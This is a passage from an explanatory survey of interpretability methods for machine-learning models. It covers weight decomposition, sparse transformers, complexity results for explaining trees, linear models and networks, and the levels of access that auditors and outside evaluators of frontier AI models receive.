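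To measure how understandable the pieces were, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four examples on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder treated as a weight decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
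| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues was no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Tuning may be part of the reason, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings usually need adjusting for each new model. But scores on the larger models stayed near chance even when Cao and colleagues tried a more favourable way of deciding when the method's pieces were active.

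However, Cao and colleagues achieve this improvement without requiring the pieces to add up to the original matrix or the unneeded ones to be removable in any combination. They tested both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Without these requirements, nothing rules out the cancelling pieces or the false matrix from the start of this section. The transcoder's good result also shows how similar this variant is to the activation methods that parameter decomposition was meant to improve on.

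### Training a model with almost no connections

A different approach is to train a new model whose weights are easier to understand. The simple circuits that Leo Gao cites in defence of full reverse-engineering come from models his team at OpenAI trained this way. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, which discourages superposition.

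The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed it well with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

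1. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the value of the first neuron to find the opening mark.
4. It copies the value of the second neuron, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close nested lists with too few brackets, which it did. Predicting an unfamiliar error is better evidence for the explanation than reproducing correct answers. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

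For a fixed number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes a model worse at predicting text. To match a dense model, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run. Making the model wider helps, but the team found it difficult to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say it will be infeasible to train leading models this way.

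The team also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker effect.

Yan and colleagues get sparse connections from an existing model instead. They approximate each matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This product is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with only a few incoming and outgoing connections. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained from scratch with equally few weights. Their method needed 20.6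 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch. However, the adjustment trained the new matrices to predict text rather than to match GPT-2, so the resulting model may no longer work the way GPT-2 does.

### Rules for single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a single rule that describes when a weight matters in any text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as short programs. For one weight in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, the rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

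To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight partly restored} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss without the weight} - \text{original loss}}$$

A good rule must have a recovery of at least 75 percent. Restoring the weight everywhere else must undo no more than 25 percent. The rule may also apply to at most half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. The strictest version of the test repeats this on ten new samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high.

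| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the feed-forward layers. The two story models have the same design apart from sparsity, so they give the fairest comparison. In the dense models, most of the rules that fitted the original text failed the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

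The rules can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers. Its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The remaining 15 percent may underestimate how many are understandable, because the rules mostly test the current token and its neighbours. They can't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string", which matters for the quotation-mark circuit. Dense models may also be explainable despite their low rates, since their meaningful parts may be combinations of weights, as parameter decomposition assumes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that a rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

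### How large are these models?

| Source | Largest model | Part explained or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | All matrices except the embeddings |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 85 million parameters outside the embeddings | Pieces used by two prompts |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion parameters | One matrix |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, 27 billion parameters | One matrix |
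| Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for simple tasks |

Cao et al. and Yan et al. also decomposed all the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2,600 times as many as the model of Bushnaq et al. The two Qwen models are large enough for practical use, but a single matrix is a very small part of either.

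Gao and colleagues hope to train a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3. If sparse and dense models learn similar circuits, researchers could use the sparse models to learn what to look for in larger systems. For now, activation methods have made more progress on deployed models. Researchers have used attribution graphs to explain some outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

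## Why do some models stay hard to explain even when fully open?

A neural network may be much harder to explain than a regression or a decision tree, even when all its weights are available. Better methods could narrow the gap, but they probably can't close it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that answering some questions about a single prediction takes far more computation for networks than for trees or linear models, provided that a widely believed but unproved assumption about computation holds.

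### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose the lender considers only whether an applicant has a steady job, savings and a guarantor. It approves anyone who has a steady job and at least one of the other two. It therefore refuses an applicant who has a steady job but neither savings nor a guarantor. That person might ask three things:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? One change is enough, either savings or a guarantor.
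- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal? It has two members, "no savings" and "no guarantor". Together they lead to a refusal with or without a job, and neither does so alone.
- What share of people with a steady job does the lender approve, if every combination of the other facts counts equally? There are four combinations, called completions, and three lead to approval, so the share is 75 percent.

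These questions concern only the model's outputs, so the answers are the same whether the lender's software contains a tree, a linear formula or a network. An outsider could find them by querying the model on all eight possible applicants. But each extra yes/no input doubles the number of possible applicants. With 60 inputs, a computer that ran a billion queries a second would need more than 36 years to test them all. Opening the model may reveal a shortcut, but the shortcuts available depend on the type of model.

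### How the difficulty grows

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model. The comparison needs four classes:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the size, such as its square.
- NP contains yes/no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. For example, anyone can check a proposed change to an application by running the model on it.
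- $\Sigma_2^p$ also contains problems where the check itself is hard. To confirm that a set of facts guarantees a refusal, a program must rule out an approval for every possible combination of the other facts.
- #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are. Researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in $\Sigma_2^p$.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

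Barceló and colleagues compared trees, linear models and ReLU networks, all with yes/no inputs:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Share of completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A program can find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision tree's decision by working up from the leaves, visiting each part of the tree only once. It labels a leaf 0 if reaching it would reverse the decision, and ∞ otherwise. It then labels each test with the smaller of two numbers, the label on the applicant's own branch and one more than the label on the other branch. Suppose the lender's tree tests for a job, then savings, then a guarantor. At the guarantor test, the applicant's own branch has the label ∞ and the other has 0, so the test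 gets 0 + 1 = 1. The savings test and the job test also get 1, so the answer is one change.

A linear model can be explained by sorting, because each input contributes separately to the score. The lender could give 2 points for a job and 1 each for savings and a guarantor, and approve applicants with at least 3 points. If an applicant has 2 points, a program can rank the possible changes by how many points they add and make the largest first until the total reaches 3. A similar ranking finds the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision.

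In a tree, the importance of a test can depend on the branch, so no single ranking of tests works. Izza and colleagues could still shorten paths quickly because their procedure only looks for a set of tests that fails if any one is removed. There may be many such sets, and finding the smallest takes a long time.

Counting is easier for trees because every possible applicant ends up in exactly one leaf. Among people with a job, half reach the leaf for savings and a quarter reach the leaf for a guarantor without savings, which adds up to 75 percent. For a linear model, a program has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. This is less difficult than the #P entry suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that the count is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a program can otherwise approximate it efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of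 networks.

### Why networks are harder

Neural networks are harder to explain because their units can act as logic gates. If the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". A network built from such units can represent any logical formula, so some questions about networks are as hard to answer as hard problems about formulas.

The proof that the smallest change is hard to find uses a problem called vertex cover. Suppose a museum needs a guard at one end or the other of every corridor, with guards at as few junctions as possible. We can build a network that has one yes/no input per junction and outputs "yes" if every corridor is covered. With no guards, it outputs "no", and the smallest change that reverses this answer is the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore solve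 the museum's problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is this hard even for someone who has all the weights.

This construction needs only a few layers, so the table can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. To separate them, Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory that treats the number of changes, $k$, separately from the size of the network. Vertex cover, for instance, takes time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the map, which is manageable for a huge museum that needs only a few guards. A small $k$ helps less with other problems, which the theory ranks in levels.

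For networks with 6 layers, finding the smallest change is a problem at level 10 or below. For networks with 36 layers, it is at least as hard as any problem at level 11. If the levels are distinct, as researchers assume, the deeper networks are harder to explain in this sense. But the theorem doesn't show a difference in difficulty between 6 layers and 12, and it covers only networks whose weights have few digits.

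### When simple models vote

A random forest loses most of the advantages of its individual trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) studies ensembles whose members vote on a decision. For voting trees, all three questions are as hard as they are for networks, and so is calculating Shapley values for the vote. TreeSHAP avoids this difficulty by explaining the sum of the trees' outputs instead of the yes/no decision. The Shapley values for that sum can be calculated by adding up the values for each tree.

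Making the trees smaller doesn't help. Suppose the museum has 50 corridors, and the forest has one tree for each corridor, which votes "yes" if there is a guard at either end, plus 49 trees that always vote "no". A "yes" majority requires all 50 corridor trees to vote "yes". The smallest change that reverses the forest's decision is therefore again the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor, even though no tree contains more than two tests.

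Using fewer trees does help, because a program can then go through every combination of leaves, one from each tree, and work out which applicants would reach them all. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 100 trees with 8 leaves each have about $10^{90}$. For a fixed number of trees, checking every combination makes most of the questions tractable, but finding the smallest guaranteeing set is already hard for one tree.

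Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This makes the computation easier, but it may not make the model easier to read, because deep trees have long paths. The advice is also little use to someone who already has a boosted model with 1,000 trees.

Linear models lose their advantage when even fewer are combined. Suppose one model votes "yes" if a weighted sum is at least 1,000, and another votes "yes" if the same sum is at most 1,000. Both vote "yes" only when the sum is exactly 1,000, and finding numbers in a list that add up to an exact target is NP-complete. Two linear models are therefore enough to make the smallest change hard to find, and with five, the smallest guaranteeing set is as hard to find as in a network. This applies only to voting, since averaging the scores of two linear models produces another linear model.

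### Searching for circuits

Researchers who look for circuits inside a network face the same kind of difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that, in plain feed-forward networks, finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete, and finding one that does so on every input is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The search remains hard in shallow networks, and also when researchers settle for an approximate answer, such as a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

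Adolfi and colleagues think that the difference between one input and all inputs partly explains why circuits that look faithful in tests can fail on other data. They also found an easier target, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output on a given input and includes one neuron known to be necessary, though any number of its other neurons may be superfluous. A popular automatic method goes through components one at a time and removes each one if the behaviour barely changes without it. This method runs too quickly to solve the hard problem in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may be why it sometimes gives interesting results.

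*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that removing one component at a time can make unnecessary components look necessary. If two components cancel each other out, like the pieces with 5 and −5 in the previous section, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves its answers unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time removal avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, and they give conditions under which that holds. They also built circuits for small image classifiers using a program that proves a circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input within a small region. All of these circuits passed that test, compared with between 9.5 and 46.5 percent, depending on the dataset, of those found by the usual method, which checks only sample inputs. The proven circuits were only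 slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while the usual method took less than a second. Such proofs aren't yet practical for the most advanced models.

### Hard to compute or hard to understand?

All the hardness results describe the worst case, and a trained network's structure may make some questions easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the mixed record of circuit-finding methods counts against it. Problems in NP also have practical solvers that often work well on large cases, so it may still be possible to explain a particular model even when the general problem is NP-complete. The restriction to yes/no inputs is a less serious limitation, since Bassan and colleagues report that their findings extend to numerical inputs.

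The comparison also measures work relative to the size of the model, which favors trees. A network with 20 hidden units can compute the rule "approve if an odd number of 20 facts are true", but a tree has to test every fact on every path, so it needs $2^{20}$ leaves, which is more than a million. Finding the smallest change is fast only relative to that enormous size. Converting a network into rules has the same drawback, because the questions become easier only after the model has become much larger.

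Even a small decision tree can become hard to explain if the explanation must consider only realistic inputs. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) imagine a tree that distinguishes pictures of 0 from pictures of 1. A program can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "0" and would no longer do so if any pixel were removed. But the guarantee has to cover every way of filling in the other pixels, including pictures of cats. Excluding such pictures requires a second model that recognises realistic ones, which may have to be a neural network. Finding the set of pixels then becomes NP-hard, even though the classifier is still a tree.

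A bigger problem for the argument is that computing an explanation is different from understanding one. A program can quickly find the smallest change that would alter a linear model's decision, even if the model is too long for anyone to take in. Conversely, a question that is hard to compute may have a simple answer, such as "savings would have been enough". Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and only experiments with people can show what people understand. The results are better evidence about which questions a lender could promise to answer for every applicant. With one tree or one linear formula, the lender could always say what would have changed the decision, but with a large network or forest it might not be able to.

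### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, organisations should use readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She mainly objects to explaining a model with a second model that imitates it. A perfect imitation could replace the original, and one that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong about one case in ten.

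This objection has less force against decompositional explanations, because some of them are exact, such as the linear equation for one region of a ReLU network. But Rudin also objects that explanations can leave out too much, and this applies to decompositional explanations as well. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

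Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as these rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
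4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A judge can check these rules by hand, and they leave less room for clerical mistakes. If people enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms will contain an error. But COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than it seems. Rudin says experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests to her that it would be readable if the company published it. The example shows that a secret model can be unnecessary, but not that a readable model can match a complex one learned from data.

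In 2018, FICO held a competition in which it asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well on the data, and a team that submitted an additive model won a prize.

Rudin explains such results by arguing that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of good models, the more likely it is to include a readable one. This is plausible for noisy outcomes such as loan defaults, but it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for any particular task, or that anyone can find it.

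Finding one can be a hard problem too. The program that produced the rules above, CORELS, looks for the rule list that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Problems of this kind are computationally hard in general, though CORELS solved the Broward County case in under a minute. So a model that is easier to explain can be harder to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that, across 216 datasets, methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train. The extra training time seems worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because an organisation trains a model occasionally but may have to explain it to thousands of people.

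### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise says that most algorithms are about equally accurate on tabular data (rows and columns, like a lender's records). *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones.

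That last figure could support either side, since the remaining 10 percent may matter a great deal to a bank or a hospital. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes more direct evidence that readable models can be less accurate. In a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, opaque ensembles were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, though only to a limited extent. The same review cites a public policy study that found no direct trade-off.

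More recently, the neural network in *XNNTab* beat the readable models on all but one of the datasets tested, where logistic regression matched it. But the network was also designed to be interpretable, using a sparse autoencoder, and on two datasets it performed as well as every black box in the comparison. This suggests that some of the performance gap between readable models and black boxes comes from using models that are too simple, rather than from readability itself. The strong results for additive models earlier in this account also support this.

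*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests 16 methods, all of them readable, so it can't settle the question. It does show that the choice among readable methods matters. For predicting numbers, additive models and short formulas found by a search program generally did best. For classification, such as deciding whether to approve a loan, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would do best. So a lender that tries one readable model and finds it inaccurate hasn't shown that it needs a black box.

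The case for readable models is weaker for images and language. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow species. She says they are about as accurate as the networks they are based on, but a neural network still calculates the similarity, so a person can read only the last step. For language, the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained need far more computation than dense models of the same ability.

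Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between datasets. It would also give courts and regulators a figure to weigh against the loss of a readable explanation.

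## What access does each method need, and why are outputs not enough?

A decompositional explanation depends on a model's construction, and models with different constructions can give the same output for every input. Someone who can only query such a model cannot tell which construction it has, because its outputs fit all of them. Any method that explains the model from its outputs alone must therefore give the same explanation for each construction, and if the constructions work differently, that explanation will be wrong for some of them.

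Networks with different activations can easily produce identical outputs. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect on the output. In the lender's network, the activation of 1.9 would become 3.8, and every applicant would still get the same score. This difference is about as minor as recording income in different units. The difference between the clock and pizza networks matters more, because they add numbers by different procedures.

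Suppose one lender's network estimates applicants' ethnicity from their addresses in a hidden unit and uses the estimate to adjust their scores. Another network computes the same scores directly from the addresses, without such a unit. A test for unequal outcomes would give the same result for both, so a regulator who wants to know whether the lender estimates ethnicity has to look inside the network. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning.

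The argument is weaker for a model as simple as the lender's regression, because an outsider can work out the whole equation from four well-chosen scores. But the outsider can't tell from those scores whether the software contains a regression or a network that behaves like one.

### Should equal outputs get equal explanations?

Sundararajan and colleagues think that models with equal outputs should get equal attributions. They call this requirement implementation invariance. If $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input, a method must give them the same attribution $A$ for any input $x$ and baseline $x'$:

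$$f = g \;\Rightarrow\; A_f(x, x') = A_g(x, x')$$

They test the requirement on two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two formulas are the same when $x_1$ is at least 1, and both networks output zero when $x_1$ is less than 1. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both output 1. For methods that need a baseline, the attributions below use zero.

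| Method | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $f$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, basic rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| LRP, with each bias's share split equally among the unit's inputs | 2.5 and −1.5 | 2 and −1 |

DeepLIFT gives different answers for $f$ and $g$ because it uses the change in each unit's sum. Between the baseline and the input, the outer unit's sum in $f$ goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. In $g$, both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole function, and that slope doesn't depend on how the network computes the function.

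Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also breaks the requirement, but this depends on the version. On ReLU networks, the basic rule is the same as gradient × input, which satisfies it. The z⁺-rule, which passes relevance only to positive contributions, can fail badly. Suppose someone rewrites the output $a$ as $a + 100d - 100d$. If $a$ and $d$ are both 1, the z⁺-rule ignores the negative term and gives $d$ about 99 percent of the relevance, although $d$ has no effect. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) makes a similar change to an image classifier, adding a layer that leaves the outputs unchanged but shifts nearly all the relevance to parts of the picture unconnected to the class score.

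*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) says that guided backpropagation also violates the requirement. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. SHAP does in general, but path-dependent TreeSHAP does not, because it gives the lender's trees A and B different explanations.

Whether breaking the requirement is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on where it starts. An applicant who asks how much their debt lowered their score shouldn't get a different answer because training started from a different point. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies the same requirement to scores that measure how input variables interact, because otherwise the scores may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. The requirement seems right for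 attributions to input variables.

The requirement would defeat the purpose of explaining how the model computes its answer, because a method that satisfies it has to explain the clock network and the pizza network in the same way. A good account of the computation should not depend on the doubling and halving of weights, but it should distinguish the clock network from the pizza network. It is less clear which intermediate differences should count.

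A method that satisfies implementation invariance gives no information that outputs couldn't provide in principle. Access to the internals only reduces the computation needed to get it. An outsider can estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time and seeing how the exact score changes. This takes 150,529 queries for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and about 7.5 million for integrated gradients with 50 steps. With access to the network, integrated gradients needs only 50 backward passes. Casper and colleagues note that many attacks on closed models estimate gradients in this inefficient way.

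### From method to access

The table gives the least access that each method needs.

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in a regression | Equation and preprocessing | Reference averages | Pen and paper |
| Shortened path through a tree | All tests and leaves | None | Under a second |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | All tests, outputs and branch counts | None | Often under a second per case |
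| Interventional TreeSHAP | All tests and outputs | Reference records | Depends on the number of records |
| Exact rules from a ReLU network | All weights and biases | None | Can double with each hidden unit |
| ECLAIRE and CGXplain | Outputs and hidden activations | Sample cases | Up to about 50 minutes on a laptop for ECLAIRE |
| Gradient, integrated gradients | Gradients | A baseline for integrated gradients | 1 to 300 gradient calculations |
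| DeepLIFT and LRP | Weights and activations | A baseline for DeepLIFT | About one backward pass |
| Linear probe | Activations at one layer | Labelled examples | Little |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one layer | A large sample of inputs | Training a second network |
| Attribution graph | Weights and activations, and permission to change activations | A large sample of text | Training transcoders for all layers |
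| Parameter decomposition | All weights, and permission to run altered versions | A large sample of text | Training a second network, possibly larger than the model |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Ability to train a new model | Training data | 100 to 1,000 times as much as for a dense model |

Anyone who has a network's weights and code, and enough hardware to run it, can calculate its activations and gradients and change them. But weights don't come with data, such as the reference records that interventional TreeSHAP needs. A sparse autoencoder can learn only the features that are active somewhere in its training sample, so an outsider with the wrong sample could miss the relevant feature.

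Permission to change a model is as important as permission to read it. With read access alone, a researcher could draw the attribution graph that leads from Dallas to Austin, but couldn't check it by swapping the model's internal "Texas" features for "California" ones. Some checks, such as the ROAR test of attribution methods, also require the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model many times.

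### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues take three of their levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets auditors fine-tune it.

They add two categories of their own. De facto white-box access lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model without letting them copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's test results.

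Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability as possible with white-box or de facto white-box access, but not with grey-box access. This is a little misleading, because grey-box access can mean access to token probabilities, which reveal little about the hidden layers, or to activations, which are enough to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

Two proposals from January 2026 set out levels for outside evaluators of leading AI models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how confident an auditor can be about a company as a whole. Each level adds to the ones before it.

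| Level | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective | More than 20 working days |
| AAL-1 | Outputs, written reasoning, raw token scores | Weeks to a few months |
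| AAL-2 | Some internal values, samples of training logs, part of the training data | Months |
| AAL-3 | Full internals of all models, the training data | Several years |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Continuous |

Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could offer AL2 now. They describe activations as grey-box access but don't include them until AL3, which they call experimental, so an evaluator at AL2 couldn't use any of the methods for networks in the earlier table. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They leave comprehensive interpretability research to AAL-3, which they thought might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate that an audit at AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the top two levels could cost several million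 dollars a year.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, since it protects trade secrets, costs less, and lets them use the same test on any kind of model. They accept that it isn't always enough, but think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. Their argument is convincing when an audit concerns outputs, such as whether a hiring tool rejects one group more often than another. However, black-box access doesn't show how the tool arrives at its scores.

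Cen and Alur also point out that evidence from queries definitely comes from the system being audited, but an auditor who receives weights has to check that the company really uses them. Brundage and colleagues propose comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. A close match over many token probabilities would be strong evidence in practice, but not proof, because different weights can give the same outputs.

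### What evaluators of leading models get

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, describes giving outside teams secure access to early versions of GPT-5. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Time was also short; evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

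In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

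METR's researchers may be able to use Anthropic's own tools for examining a model, but excluding architecture from their access makes decompositional explanations harder. It is hard to explain how a network computes something without knowing what layers it has or how they connect.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire's work is the closest of the four to decompositional explanation. Its researchers will analyse the internals of models during training, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement looks more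 like help with development than an independent check.

The other agreements give less access than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who objects that the assessors can't read internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

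Even generous access may be hard to use in the time available. Mother Jones describes an earlier investigation at OpenAI in which three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Looking inside without taking the weights away

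Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models. Several arrangements let outsiders analyse a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but each still leaves something exposed.

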